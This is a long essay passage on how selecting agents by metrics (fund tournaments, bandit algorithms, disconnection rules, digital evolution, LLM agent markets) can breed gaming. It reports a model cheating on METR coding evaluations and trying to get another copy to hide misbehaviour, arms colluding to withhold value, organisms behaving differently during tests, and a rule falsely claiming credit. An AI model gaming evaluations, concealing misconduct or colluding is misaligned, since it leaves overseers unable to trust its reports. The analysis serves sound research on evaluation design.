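For 10 per cent a year over ten years, this is 1/1.1¹⁰, or 38.6 per cent. The imitator doesn't need to know anything about how the skilled manager invests. In an example with a 5 per cent risk-free return, the skilled manager earns over $80 million in fees in ten years, and the imitator can expect over $40 million. Foster and Young add that it makes little difference to investors whether such a manager is a swindler or sincerely believes in a strategy that has been lucky so far.

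They tested several common remedies. One is a high-water mark, which allows a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous peak. This doesn't deter the imitator, because the fund reaches a new peak every year until it collapses. Another is requiring managers to invest their own money in the fund, which also doesn't change the imitator's expected final wealth relative to the skilled manager's.

Delaying the bonus for ten years also leaves the imitator a large reward. Foster and Young put the expected final bonus at $43.3 million, but that seems to be the bonus if the fund survives. Multiplying it by the 38.6 per cent chance of survival gives about $17 million. The imitator collects management fees during those years as well.

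Penalties fail because a penalty large enough to keep out imitators who care only about their average gain also keeps out skilled managers. Suppose each manager must deposit $1 million for a year and loses it if the fund collapses. A skilled manager could have earned an extra $100,000 by investing that money, so the job is worthwhile only if the fee exceeds $100,000. An imitator receives the fee and keeps the deposit ten times out of eleven, and loses the deposit the other time, so an imitator also breaks even at a fee of $100,000.

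This last argument may not apply to software. A customer-service agent that solves problems well can't use that skill to earn a return on a deposit, so a penalty might deter imitators without deterring good agents. But disconnection by itself is a weak penalty, because the agent or its owner loses the same amount whether the damage was small or enormous.

Risk aversion could also deter an imitator. Foster and Young reply that a manager can spread the risk over several funds that appear to be separate. A vendor could do the same with many agents, though copies that share a fault may all fail together.

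The impossibility result depends on the selector seeing only returns. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* makes an exception for contracts that come with disclosure of positions and strategies. For an agent, the equivalent would be logs of its actions and the right to inspect its code and prompt. Another approach is to limit what the manager can do. He and Xiong (2008), in *Delegated Asset Management, Investment Mandates, and Capital Immobility*, argue that the possibility of rare large losses outside a manager's assigned market helps explain why institutions impose narrow mandates. An operator does something similar when it withholds tools that an agent doesn't need.

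*Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* proposes contracts that would remove the reason to hide such risks. A selector that ranks agents by short records of success has none of these protections.

### Agents that hold back value

An operator may send each new job to whichever agent has done best so far, while still trying the others occasionally. Computer scientists call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines, and call each option an arm. A good algorithm has low regret, meaning that over many rounds it earns nearly as much as always choosing the single best arm would have.

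In *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) studied a model in which each arm the selector chooses receives a private reward and decides how much of it to pass on. The arms might be agents from different vendors, where each vendor keeps part of the value of a job as a fee.

In their example, arm 1 always produces 1 and arm 2 always produces 0.8. If the arms compete, arm 1 can pass on slightly more than 0.8, be chosen in nearly every round and keep about 0.2 each time. If both pass nothing to the selector, it has no reason to prefer either and chooses each about half the time. Arm 1 then keeps 0.5 per round on average and arm 2 keeps 0.4, so both do better than under competition.

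Braverman and colleagues proved that such collusion is possible against any algorithm with low regret. The algorithm still meets its guarantee, because when every arm passes on little or nothing, no arm is a much better choice than the others. The arms don't need to communicate, or even to see what the others pass on. An arm with less than its share of the work passes on a tiny amount, while the arm that is ahead passes on nothing, and this pulls the algorithm back towards an even split. Neither arm gains much by breaking the arrangement, which ends if one gets too far ahead and the other starts passing on everything.

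This proves only that a bad equilibrium exists, and agents may not reach it. The arms need to know the selector's algorithm so they can estimate how likely it is to choose them next. With more than two arms, the proof also requires the best arm's lead over the second to be small, because an arm with a large lead would do better by winning nearly all the work than by sharing it equally.

The selector can do much better with a different rule. It first asks each arm to report its average reward, and it allocates extra rounds at the end so that reporting honestly is each arm's best strategy. It then tells the arm with the highest average to hand over the second-highest average every round, and stops using that arm the first time it hands over a different amount. In the example, the selector receives about 0.8 per round and arm 1 keeps 0.2. No rule can guarantee the selector more than the second-best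 arm's average.

The threat of disconnection works well here, but only under demanding conditions. All the learning happens at the start, so the rule fails if the arms' abilities change later. An arm must also have savings or credit to make the agreed payment after a round in which it earned less. A customer-service agent can't store solved tickets for a bad week, so a rule this strict would disconnect good agents for ordinary bad luck.

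Because the selector tries every option, owners can also gain extra trials by entering many copies of the same agent. *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication* (2021) studies how to design algorithms that resist this. An operator could reduce the problem by dividing trials first among owners, then among each owner's agents.

### How fund managers respond

Mutual funds, which invest the public's pooled savings, offer evidence on how people react to such rules. Investors put most new money into the funds with the best recent results but withdraw little from poor performers. Fund companies charge a percentage of the money they manage, so a company earns much more if its fund finishes near the top, but only slightly less if it finishes last than if it finishes just below the middle.

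In *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (1996), Brown, Harlow and Starks tested whether this leads managers who are behind to take more risk. They studied 334 growth-oriented funds and treated each calendar year as a separate contest. They classed each fund as a winner or loser by its return up to July, then compared the variability of its returns before and after midyear, a method Brown and Starks describe in *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, an article for the magazine strategy+business. Losers were more likely than winners to show an above-average increase in risk, and the pattern was stronger in the later years of the study.

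In the article's example of a contract that would produce this behaviour, a manager earns a bonus of 100 per cent of salary for finishing in the top quarter of the rankings, 50 per cent for finishing between there and the median, and nothing for finishing below the median. A manager who is below the median in July has no bonus to lose. Brown and Starks note in passing that terrible losses might get the manager fired.

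Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2009) focused on that possibility in *Employment risk, compensation incentives, and managerial risk taking*. They reasoned that the hope of a bonus encourages a losing manager to take risks, while the fear of dismissal discourages it, since a failed gamble could cost the manager the job. To separate the two incentives, they compared rising and falling stock markets. After a falling market, funds take in less new money, bonuses shrink, more funds close and more managers lose their jobs.

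In a 2008 version of the paper, Kempf and colleagues studied 18,924 yearly observations of US funds from 1980 to 2003. They report that midyear losers increased risk more than winners when markets rose, and less than winners when markets fell. The difference was larger when the market rose or fell more strongly. The results held after they accounted for fund characteristics and for limits on risk that some managers face.

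Kempf and colleagues also measured risk in a way better suited to the question, using the shares each fund held to estimate the risk its manager intended to take. Poor stock returns tend to be followed by more volatile ones, as *Fund performance and subsequent risk* (Karoui and Meier, 2015) points out, so a losing fund's returns may become more variable even if its manager changes nothing. Estimating intended risk from holdings avoids much of this problem. Market conditions are still an indirect measure of the fear of dismissal, and falling markets may make managers cautious for other reasons.

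Other work also finds that fund managers are cautious when their fund might close. In the model in *The Economics of Hedge Funds*, a manager who is indifferent to risk still borrows less after poor results, because the manager keeps earning fees if the fund survives. The Hedge Fund Journal's *Lock in Profits or Put It All on Black* reports that managers far below the level needed for a bonus tended not to gamble to win back their losses.

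But the threat doesn't make everyone cautious. *Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking* finds a roughly U-shaped pattern, in which fund managers far behind or far ahead of their peers take more risk than those in between. Among managers with the same performance, those more likely to be dismissed tend to take less risk.

These findings fit the arithmetic of the cut-off at 75. A manager who will probably keep the job by playing safe has a reason to do so, but one who is almost certain to lose it anyway has little reason to be careful. An operator that wants careful agents should therefore avoid leaving many of them with no safe way to stay online.

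People also have reasons for restraint that an agent facing disconnection may lack. Kempf and colleagues note that a disastrous result can ruin a manager's reputation and end any chance of another job in the industry. An agent that is permanently disconnected won't have another job, but its vendor may have a reputation to protect, which could restrain the agent if the vendor controls how it works.

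### Gaming by current AI agents

Recent AI agents exploit weaknesses in the way people score them. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tried to measure the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

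METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup.

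The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. An estimate over 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR's tasks are reliable, and discarding the attempts leaves no data for several informative long tasks. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of its best competitors.

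An operator choosing between models by this score would reach opposite conclusions depending on whether the judge caught the cheating. According to Transformer, 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. If the judge had missed the cheating, the operator would have kept GPT-5.6 Sol and disconnected both Claude models.

METR's report mentions no threat of disconnection, so the tests don't show that the model cheated to stay online. Training may have rewarded the model for high scores regardless of how it got them, and METR thinks the wording of the prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. The result still matters for an operator that ranks agents, because an agent can game the metric without knowing that its score determines whether it stays online.

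OpenAI also told METR about incidents during its own use of the model, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared such incidents. It would worry more if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

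Selection can produce the same misleading improvement. Suppose that, of 100 agents, 20 cheat openly and 20 cheat discreetly. At each review, the operator catches 90 per cent of the open cheats and 10 per cent of the discreet ones. At the first review it catches 20 cheats, disconnects them and replaces them with copies of the remaining agents, keeping the proportion of each type the same. At the next review it catches only four or five. Detected cheating has fallen by more than three quarters, but 25 of the 100 agents still cheat, nearly all of them discreetly.

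## Selection experiments with animals, programs and robots

The hens, simple programs and robots in selection experiments had no information about the selection rule, so incentives can't explain how these populations changed.

### Hens selected by the cage

Laying hens that share a cage often peck one another, sometimes to death. In 1982 William Muir, a poultry geneticist at Purdue University, began breeding a line of White Leghorns that could live together. As Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, explains, he housed each family of hens with the same father in one cage, then kept or rejected the whole family according to how the group did. Mortality fell by almost nine tenths in four generations:

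| Measure over one year | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per 100 hens per day | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation, while the rate of laying kept rising by about 4 percentage points per generation. The hens produced more eggs mainly because they lived longer. If they had survived for 348 days but laid at the old rate, each would have produced about 181 eggs, so longer survival alone accounts for 90 of the 146 extra eggs.

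A more dramatic version of this experiment is popular. In Prosocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), which introduces an interview with Muir, the biologist David Sloan Wilson says that Muir also bred a second line from the most productive hen in each cage. According to Wilson, these hens had succeeded by bullying their neighbours, and after several generations six of the nine hens in a cage were dead. The magazine *Purdue Alumnus* credits a similar result to the 1996 paper.

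Muir's 1996 paper compared the group-selected hens with an unselected line, not with hens selected individually. He kept the unselected hens one to a cage, as the review *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* confirms. Their mortality was 9.1 per cent, so the group-selected hens died no more often in shared cages than unselected hens did alone. Because no unselected hens were kept in shared cages, some of the group-selected hens' improvement could be due to better care of those cages, though a fall in mortality from 68 to 8.8 per cent is hard to explain that way.

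The dead hens in the story may have come from a commercial strain. Muir said in the interview that a poultry company was outraged that he had demonstrated his results using its birds in full light and with untrimmed beaks. Craig and Muir (1996) also included a commercial strain when they compared the behaviour of different stocks. According to Muir, egg producers had begun testing hens in individual cages to count each bird's eggs. A hen alone in a cage gains nothing by bullying, so this testing doesn't reward aggression, but it doesn't remove aggressive birds either. However, Muir didn't dispute Wilson's account and said he had expected the results.

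An experiment with Japanese quail comes closer to testing the popular claim. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes two lines of quail that had limited access to food and that researchers selected for weight at six weeks. In the first line, they selected only for genes that affected a bird's own weight. In the second, they also selected for genes that affected its companions' weight. Over 23 rounds, the second line gained about 0.52 grams per round. The first line gained no weight, and its deaths rose by about 0.32 per round. Both estimates are only about twice their margins of uncertainty, so the evidence is weaker than the story about the hens suggests.

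The quail result follows from arithmetic. If an animal adds D to its own output and S to that of each companion, its total effect on a group of n animals is D + (n − 1)S. If a customer-service agent in a team of ten closes five more tickets than average but causes each of the other nine to close one fewer, its total effect is 5 − 9 = −4. The team would do better without it, although it ranks first. Muir notes that in a group of 16 pigs, a pig's effect on each companion counts 15 times.

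### Which groups to select

According to *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups*, selection by group works best when groups are small, their members are close relatives, few individuals move between groups, and survivors of failed groups do not breed in new ones. Muir points out that if all members of a group are clones, selecting individuals has the same effect as selecting groups, because each animal experiences the effects of its own genes.

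Software operators can easily create groups of clones. In the earlier example of agents that pass their hard tickets to a partner, passers appear to perform very well when paired with ordinary agents. If the operator instead pairs each agent with its own copy, two ordinary agents close 160 tickets together and two passers close 140. Disconnecting the lowest-ranked agents then removes the passers, whether the operator ranks agents singly or by pair.

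Group selection may not always require related members. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* cites experiments in which Wade changed the population size of randomly formed groups of flour beetles by selecting whole groups, but not by selecting individual beetles. Muir thinks selecting random groups achieves little but doesn't make matters worse, whereas selecting individuals within them almost always increases competition.

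A group that does well on its own may do badly when mixed with outsiders. Muir says that Newsham Hybrids, a pig-breeding company, greatly improved its animals' welfare by selecting groups. After the company was sold, the new owners got rid of these lines because the pigs lost fights when mixed with others. An operator who selects a team of cooperative agents could have the same problem if it later adds agents from another vendor.

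### Robots that stopped revealing food

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) studied competition among individuals whose groups contain no close relatives. They simulated 1,000 robots in groups of ten. Each group searched a three-metre square arena for food and tried to avoid poison. Food and poison both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. A robot gained a point for each unit of time near food and lost one for each unit near poison.

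The robots could also emit blue light, which was visible to the others. Emitting light had no direct effect on the score. After each generation, the researchers took the 200 robots with the best individual scores, recombined and mutated the settings of their neural networks, and assigned the 1,000 offspring to groups at random. They did this for 500 generations and repeated the whole experiment 20 times.

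At first the robots emitted light at random. As they got better at finding food and staying near it, more blue light came from around the food and attracted rivals. Only eight of the ten robots could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed one another away. After about 50 generations, robots were much less likely to light up near food than near poison. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of the robots never lit up near food.

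The light still conveyed some information, because 11.2 per cent of the robots emitted it more than half the time they were near food. Mitri and colleagues explain that as fewer robots lit up near food, blue light became a less useful signal and the other robots became less attracted to it. A robot that did light up therefore lost less by it, and selection against the signal weakened. In a comparison experiment in which the researchers made all the robots emit light at random, attraction to the light kept increasing.

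Relatedness was constant in the 2009 experiment but varied in an earlier one. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues found that communication evolved readily when group members were genetically similar and when the researchers selected whole groups. When they selected individuals in groups of unrelated robots, deceptive signals evolved and the groups performed worse.

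*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of stories from researchers, describes some deceptive signals between robots. Some robots lit up near poison after their competitors had come to treat blue light as a sign of food. Others still lit up at the food but drove behind it, which hid their light from the rest. The controllers were simple neural networks, so this deception required no understanding of what a rival believed. An operator that individually ranks agents from different vendors creates conditions similar to those in the groups of unrelated robots.

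Cooperation can also survive because its genes are linked to others that an organism needs. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in Aevol, a simulation of evolving genomes, in which organisms released a substance that helped their neighbours. When researchers made the substance more burdensome to produce, most populations quickly lost the genes responsible. Some consistently kept them, often because the genes overlapped with others essential to survival, so a mutation that stopped the cooperation would usually have damaged those too. Here a correlated response preserved a useful trait, whereas the company that ranked agents by closures lost a useful trait through the same kind of response.

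### Taking credit for other programs' work

When several programs contribute to a result, the selector has to decide how much credit each one deserves. If a program can gain credit or resources without contributing, it will spread. This happened in Tierra, a virtual world of self-copying programs that Tom Ray developed in 1990. Lehman and colleagues report that parasites evolved which had no copying code and used their neighbours' code instead. This made them shorter and so faster to copy. Other programs then evolved that captured the parasites' computing time.

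Douglas Lenat had a similar problem with EURISKO, a program that used rules of thumb to make discoveries and invent new rules. Each rule had a number for its worth, which rose when the rule contributed to something valuable. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat describes a new rule that quickly reached almost the highest possible worth. He found that whenever another rule made a valuable conjecture, the new rule added its own name to the list of discoverers.

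This was hard to prevent because the rules had access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguards Lenat might add. He eventually put a small part of the code in a layer that the rules couldn't modify. A company whose agents can edit their own ticket records would need similar protection. It would still have to decide how to divide credit among programs that shared the work.

Eric Baum used a market to divide the credit among agents in a system called Hayek, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (2000), by Baum and Igor Durdanovic, describes a version in which the agents were small programs that worked together on tasks such as rearranging coloured blocks into a required stack. Agents bid for the right to act, which only one could hold at a time. The winner paid the previous owner, made its moves and sold the right to the next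 winner. The agent that held the right when the task was complete received a reward.

Suppose the reward is 100. Agent A pays 20 for the right to act, moves some blocks into place and sells the improved position to agent B for 60. B finishes the stack and collects the reward, so each makes a profit of 40. If another agent instead buys the position from A for 60 and does nothing, it can't expect to sell it for more than 60. If that agent misplaces a block, the next buyer should offer less, and the agent bears the loss.

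Hayek used two rules to prevent free-riding. Under the property rule, everything had an owner, so an agent couldn't claim part of a result without paying for it. Under the second rule, conservation of money, agents could pass money to one another but couldn't create it, and new money entered only as a reward for solving the task. Without this rule, an agent could have become rich by exploiting the payment system, much as Lenat's rule raised its own worth. The system removed agents that lost their money, while rich agents produced altered copies of themselves.

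Baum and Durdanovic report that Hayek learned to solve almost all random block problems with goal stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods managed stacks of at most eight. Hayek's market depends on buyers recognising a better position, which is harder when nobody can tell for months whether work was useful. The market also passes on any fault in the final reward, such as paying for closed tickets rather than solved problems.

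### Programs that did less during the test

The rules of a test can also shape how programs behave during it. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Charles Ofria in Avida, a system of digital organisms, which are short programs that copy themselves. Organisms that complete certain computing tasks run faster and so copy themselves faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms withstand harmful mutations, without the effects of faster copying, so he paused the system after every mutation and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. He removed any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent.

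Copying rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that he had always used the same inputs in the test. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, which let them pass the test while copying quickly everywhere else. This didn't require them to know they were in a test, because any mutation that linked the test inputs to slower copying helped its carriers survive.

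Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose, because organisms evolved that performed the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test and could then benefit from the tasks outside it. Only about 3 per cent of such organisms would have passed five independent tests, but an organism that performed the tasks one time in ten would still have had a 59 per cent chance of passing all five.

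In the end, he tracked copying rates along each line of descent while the organisms were running normally, and removed any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. A company could likewise check its agents' work on real tickets instead of in a separate test, which an agent could pass by behaving differently than it does on the job.

### What the anecdotes can show

Lehman and colleagues collected such stories by asking for them on mailing lists for digital evolution researchers. They received 90 submissions and selected 32 anecdotes, representing the work of more than 50 researchers, for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The people who submitted the chosen stories became co-authors, so the accounts are mostly first-hand.

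The collection shows that these failures are possible, but not how often they happen. Researchers had little reason to submit experiments that went as expected, and the editors chose the best stories from those they received. Nobody counted the experiments from which the stories came. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers to measure how common such surprises are. They think the most common surprise is selecting for something other than what the researcher intended, but even if they are right, this doesn't tell us how many experiments fail.

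The stories are more useful for showing what can go wrong. Several involve GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by selecting altered versions that pass more tests. When researchers gave it a faulty sorting program, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which the tests accepted as sorted. Another time, a version deleted the files that contained the correct answers. The scoring code then gave perfect scores to that version and all its competitors, so the scores no longer distinguished good repairs from bad ones.

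In a class tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on a board without edges, one program evolved to win by making a move extremely far away. Other students' programs expanded their records of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. Selection based only on the number of wins would have copied this program.

Researchers could often correct such problems, though some attempts ended before they did. Lehman and colleagues report that GenProg eventually produced working repairs after researchers improved the scoring or restricted what programs could do. When William Punch's team searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, their program placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists who had supplied the energy model corrected it. They ended the collaboration after the next results broke another physical law.

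Strict selection can also remove programs that would have become useful later. In another Avida experiment, Richard Lenski and colleagues studied how a complex function that compares two numbers evolved. It appeared in about half the populations, in some cases after harmful mutations that later proved necessary. Two of these mutations cut an organism's fitness by half. A rule that immediately removed any organism that did worse than its parent would have ended those lines of descent. Other researchers let programs evolve their own mutation rates, expecting better results. Because most mutations are harmful in the short term, selection reduced the rates to zero, and the populations lost the variation they needed to improve.

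### Laboratories selected by publications

A field's methods can decline even if no one changes their own methods to publish more, though some people do. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) used a computer model of 100 laboratories to show how this can happen. The laboratories never cheat, and they don't change their methods in response to incentives. Their methods spread when a successful laboratory gives rise to a new one, as when a former student starts a research group.

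Each laboratory has a power W, which is its chance of detecting a true effect, and an effort e between 1 and 100. Its false-positive rate, the chance that it finds an effect that doesn't exist, is

α = W/(1 + (1 − W)e).

More effort reduces false positives but slows the work. In the model, a laboratory with effort e starts a study at each step with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e. One in ten new hypotheses is true, and journals publish all positive results about new hypotheses but no negative ones.

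With power fixed at 0.8, these rules give the following results for a laboratory that studies only new hypotheses:

| | Effort 75 (starting value) | Effort 1 (minimum) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a study per step | 0.63 | 1 |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 67% |
| Publications per step | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| True findings per step | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Share of publications that are false | 36% | 88% |

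A laboratory that makes the minimum effort publishes almost nine times as much as one that starts with an effort of 75. It publishes slightly more true findings, but also many more false ones. Someone who counted only publications, or even only true findings, would conclude that it was the better laboratory.

At each step, Smaldino and McElreath's model removes the oldest of ten randomly chosen laboratories. It then chooses another ten at random and copies the one with the highest total reward, sometimes with small changes. When the researchers let effort evolve over a million steps, effort fell and the false-positive rate rose. Because removal depended only on age, the whole effect came from copying the most successful laboratories.

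Smaldino and McElreath also tested whether checking earlier results would prevent the decline. They made every replication publishable and gave it half the reward of a new finding. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the reward it had received for publishing that finding. When half of all studies were replications, effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum. The most successful laboratories were careless ones that avoided being checked.

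Replications also become less informative as methods deteriorate. At the starting values, a replication fails for 95 per cent of false findings and 20 per cent of true ones. When every laboratory makes the minimum effort, it fails for only 33 per cent of false findings and still 20 per cent of true ones. A company that lets its agents grade one another's work could have the same problem, because selection can make the agents careless in their grading as well as in their work.

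In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the model from its written description and confirmed the main finding. They also found a coding error in the original program. When laboratories' tendency to replicate could evolve, the program used the starting value of 1 per cent for every laboratory instead of each laboratory's own value. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) published a correction, which left their conclusions unchanged.

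In the corrected version, nearly all studies were replications after about 730,000 steps, and then new research took over again. This happened because replication earns more than new research until effort has fallen very low. Leaving aside the penalties for findings that fail to replicate, a replication always earns 0.5, while a study of a new hypothesis earns an average of 0.125 at an effort of 75 and 0.68 at the minimum effort. Replication didn't preserve careful methods, because a quick replication earned as much as a careful one and left time for more studies.

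Some evidence suggests that real research has failed to improve, as the model would predict. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, published over about five decades. Average power to detect small effects was only 0.24, with no sign of improvement, although statisticians had complained about low power since 1962. This doesn't establish that selection is the cause, since researchers may also deliberately choose small studies to publish more. Smaldino and McElreath think selection and deliberate choice are probably both involved.

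## Experiments that remove and replace language-model agents

A language-model agent can inherit traits through its prompt, so researchers can read what selection has changed. In the market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, populations of 20 agents answered one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. A typical problem was to find the difference between two products of five-digit numbers. Every agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and only the system prompts differed. The first 20 prompts were rewordings of a short original that described an assistant for an arithmetic-answering service.

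### A market that removes bankrupt agents

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, each wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers carried no penalty, but each token of output cost 1 unit.

An agent went offline when its balance fell below zero. The program then randomly chose one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote that survivor's prompt "with variation". A new agent received the rewritten prompt and 1,000 units.

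In the market with fines, an agent that answers correctly with probability p earns an average of

100 − 500(1 − p)

units per round, so it breaks even at 80 per cent accuracy. Agents in the first round were right only 37 per cent of the time. At that rate an agent loses 215 units per round and goes bankrupt in the fifth round.

In the market with a token price, an agent that writes T tokens earns 100 − T units per round. The average agent wrote 309 tokens in the first round, so it lost 209 units and at that rate would also have gone bankrupt in the fifth. An agent that wrote 150 tokens per round would have lost 50 units each time and lasted four times as long. An agent could therefore be copied without making a profit, if it lost money more slowly than most of the others.

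Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times. They also ran a neutral control ten times. The control had no payments, and in each round they replaced two random agents with rewritten copies of other random agents.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Adjusted p | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 0.016 | 312 to 443 | 0.016 |
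| Price per token | 37% to 10% | 0.020 | 309 to 160 | 0.016 |
| Neutral control | 38% to 67% | 0.117 | 310 to 383 | 0.129 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing had really changed, adjusted for the paper's twelve comparisons. Agents in the same run are related, so the tests count each run as one observation.

Accuracy collapsed in the market with a token price, although no rule rewarded wrong answers. The researchers had switched off the model's separate thinking mode, so an agent could work through a problem only by writing out the steps, which used tokens. The correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, and it was almost as strong in the neutral control, at 0.78, so it comes from the model and not from the market. The fall in accuracy is therefore a correlated response to selection for lower token use.

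The prompts changed accordingly. Late prompts in the market with fines included instructions to work step by step and double-check. In the other market, one late prompt began "You are a silent calculator", and another included "Silence is mandatory".

### What the neutral control adds

Accuracy in the neutral control rose by 29 percentage points without any selection. The rise wasn't statistically significant, but with only ten runs, a real trend could easily go undetected. Claude may tend to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them, which would lead the agents to write out more working and get more answers right.

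Comparison with the control changes how much of the result selection can explain. In the market with fines, accuracy rose by 57 points but ended only 27 points above the control (adjusted p = 0.041). Without the control, a reader might have attributed all 57 points to selection. Under the token price, accuracy fell by 27 points but ended 57 points below the control, so selection may have counteracted a tendency for accuracy to rise.

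Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four changes in the two markets to selection. The exception is the rise in token use under fines. Agents in the market with fines ended at 443 tokens and the control at 383, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Why the agents could not have been scheming

These agents lacked the information they would have needed to scheme to stay online. They had no feedback or memory, couldn't communicate with one another, and had no information about the payments or the possibility of going bankrupt. The model that rewrote the prompts received only a parent's prompt and an instruction to vary it, with no information about the market.

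A prompt that called for silence could therefore appear by accident. An agent with that prompt wrote fewer tokens, stayed solvent for longer and had more chances to be copied. The agent may well have followed its instructions on purpose, but it had no information that doing so would keep it online. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), by contrast, agents rewrite their own prompts to win contracts, so the change happens within individual agents.

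### How the populations lost variety

Each run began with 20 founders. In 8 of the 10 runs with a token price, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. This happened in none of the neutral runs.

| Condition | Founders with surviving descendants | Share of final agents from the leading founder |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 5.1 | 47% |
| Price per token | 1.3 | 93% |
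| Neutral control | 6.7 | 32% |

Random removal alone eliminated about two thirds of the founding lines, because a line that loses its last member can't return. The market with a token price removed an average of 1.99 agents per round, almost the same as the control's 2, so its further loss of variety comes from which agents it removed and copied. The market with fines removed only 0.74 per round, which makes it harder to compare with the control.

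Counting founders doesn't measure how much the prompts differ, since one founder's descendants could in principle become very diverse. But repeated rewriting by a language model may reduce variety. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models alter small programs for moving an agent around a grid. The researchers accepted every valid change for 300 steps, so there was no selection.

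The models kept producing the same few program structures. In 87 per cent of the chains of changes, more than 93 per cent of the changes produced a structure that had already appeared in that chain. Most of the differences were small substitutions, such as turning left instead of right. A conventional method that replaced random parts of the program did not converge to a comparable degree.

Programs in such a restricted language can vary less than English prompts, so the effect may be weaker in a population of agents. Gurkan and colleagues also found that the rate of convergence depended on the model and the wording of the instruction. An operator who relies on a language model to produce new variants should still check that they differ.

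### How far the market result extends

Pilgrim and colleagues tested one model on one kind of arithmetic. They used a pilot run to help set the population size, number of rounds and rewriting instruction. Their agents didn't trade or compete for customers directly. The paper appeared in October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to repeat the experiment.

The experiment also lacked a market that charged for both tokens and mistakes, which Pilgrim and colleagues suggest as a next step. Their averages allow a rough estimate of the result. An agent that is right 94 per cent of the time and writes 443 tokens per answer would pay 283 units more for tokens, at one unit each, than an agent that is right 10 per cent of the time and writes 160. It would also make 0.84 fewer mistakes per answer, so it would come out ahead if the fine for a mistake were more than 283/0.84, or about 337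 units. With a smaller fine, the market would still favour the inaccurate agent, though some other prompt might do better than either.

A customer has to notice a mistake before imposing a fine for it. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that poor agents seem less likely to succeed where people verify the work, but that in some fields people can't or don't verify it.

Bankruptcy can also accompany better performance if agents earn their money from good results. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built a language-model version of Baum's Hayek market, with similar rules for payment, removal and copying. Their agents share one unchanging model but have different prompts and bids, and each pays rent between tasks.

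On a set of mathematics problems, the market's accuracy rose from 15.9 per cent to 57.0 per cent in the best run. The average over runs was 43.9 per cent, below the 51.9 per cent that the same model scores working alone. This comparison puts the market at a disadvantage, because each of its agents could write only short outputs. On questions about company finances, the full system averaged 52.5 per cent, compared with 33.5 per cent without copying from rich agents.

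These gains don't come from selection alone. When an agent goes bankrupt, the system can amend its prompt to try to correct the failure, which is closer to learning than to selection. Qi and colleagues compared the full system with several reduced versions, but none of the versions in their main comparisons removes agents at random.

### Selection in a game of giving

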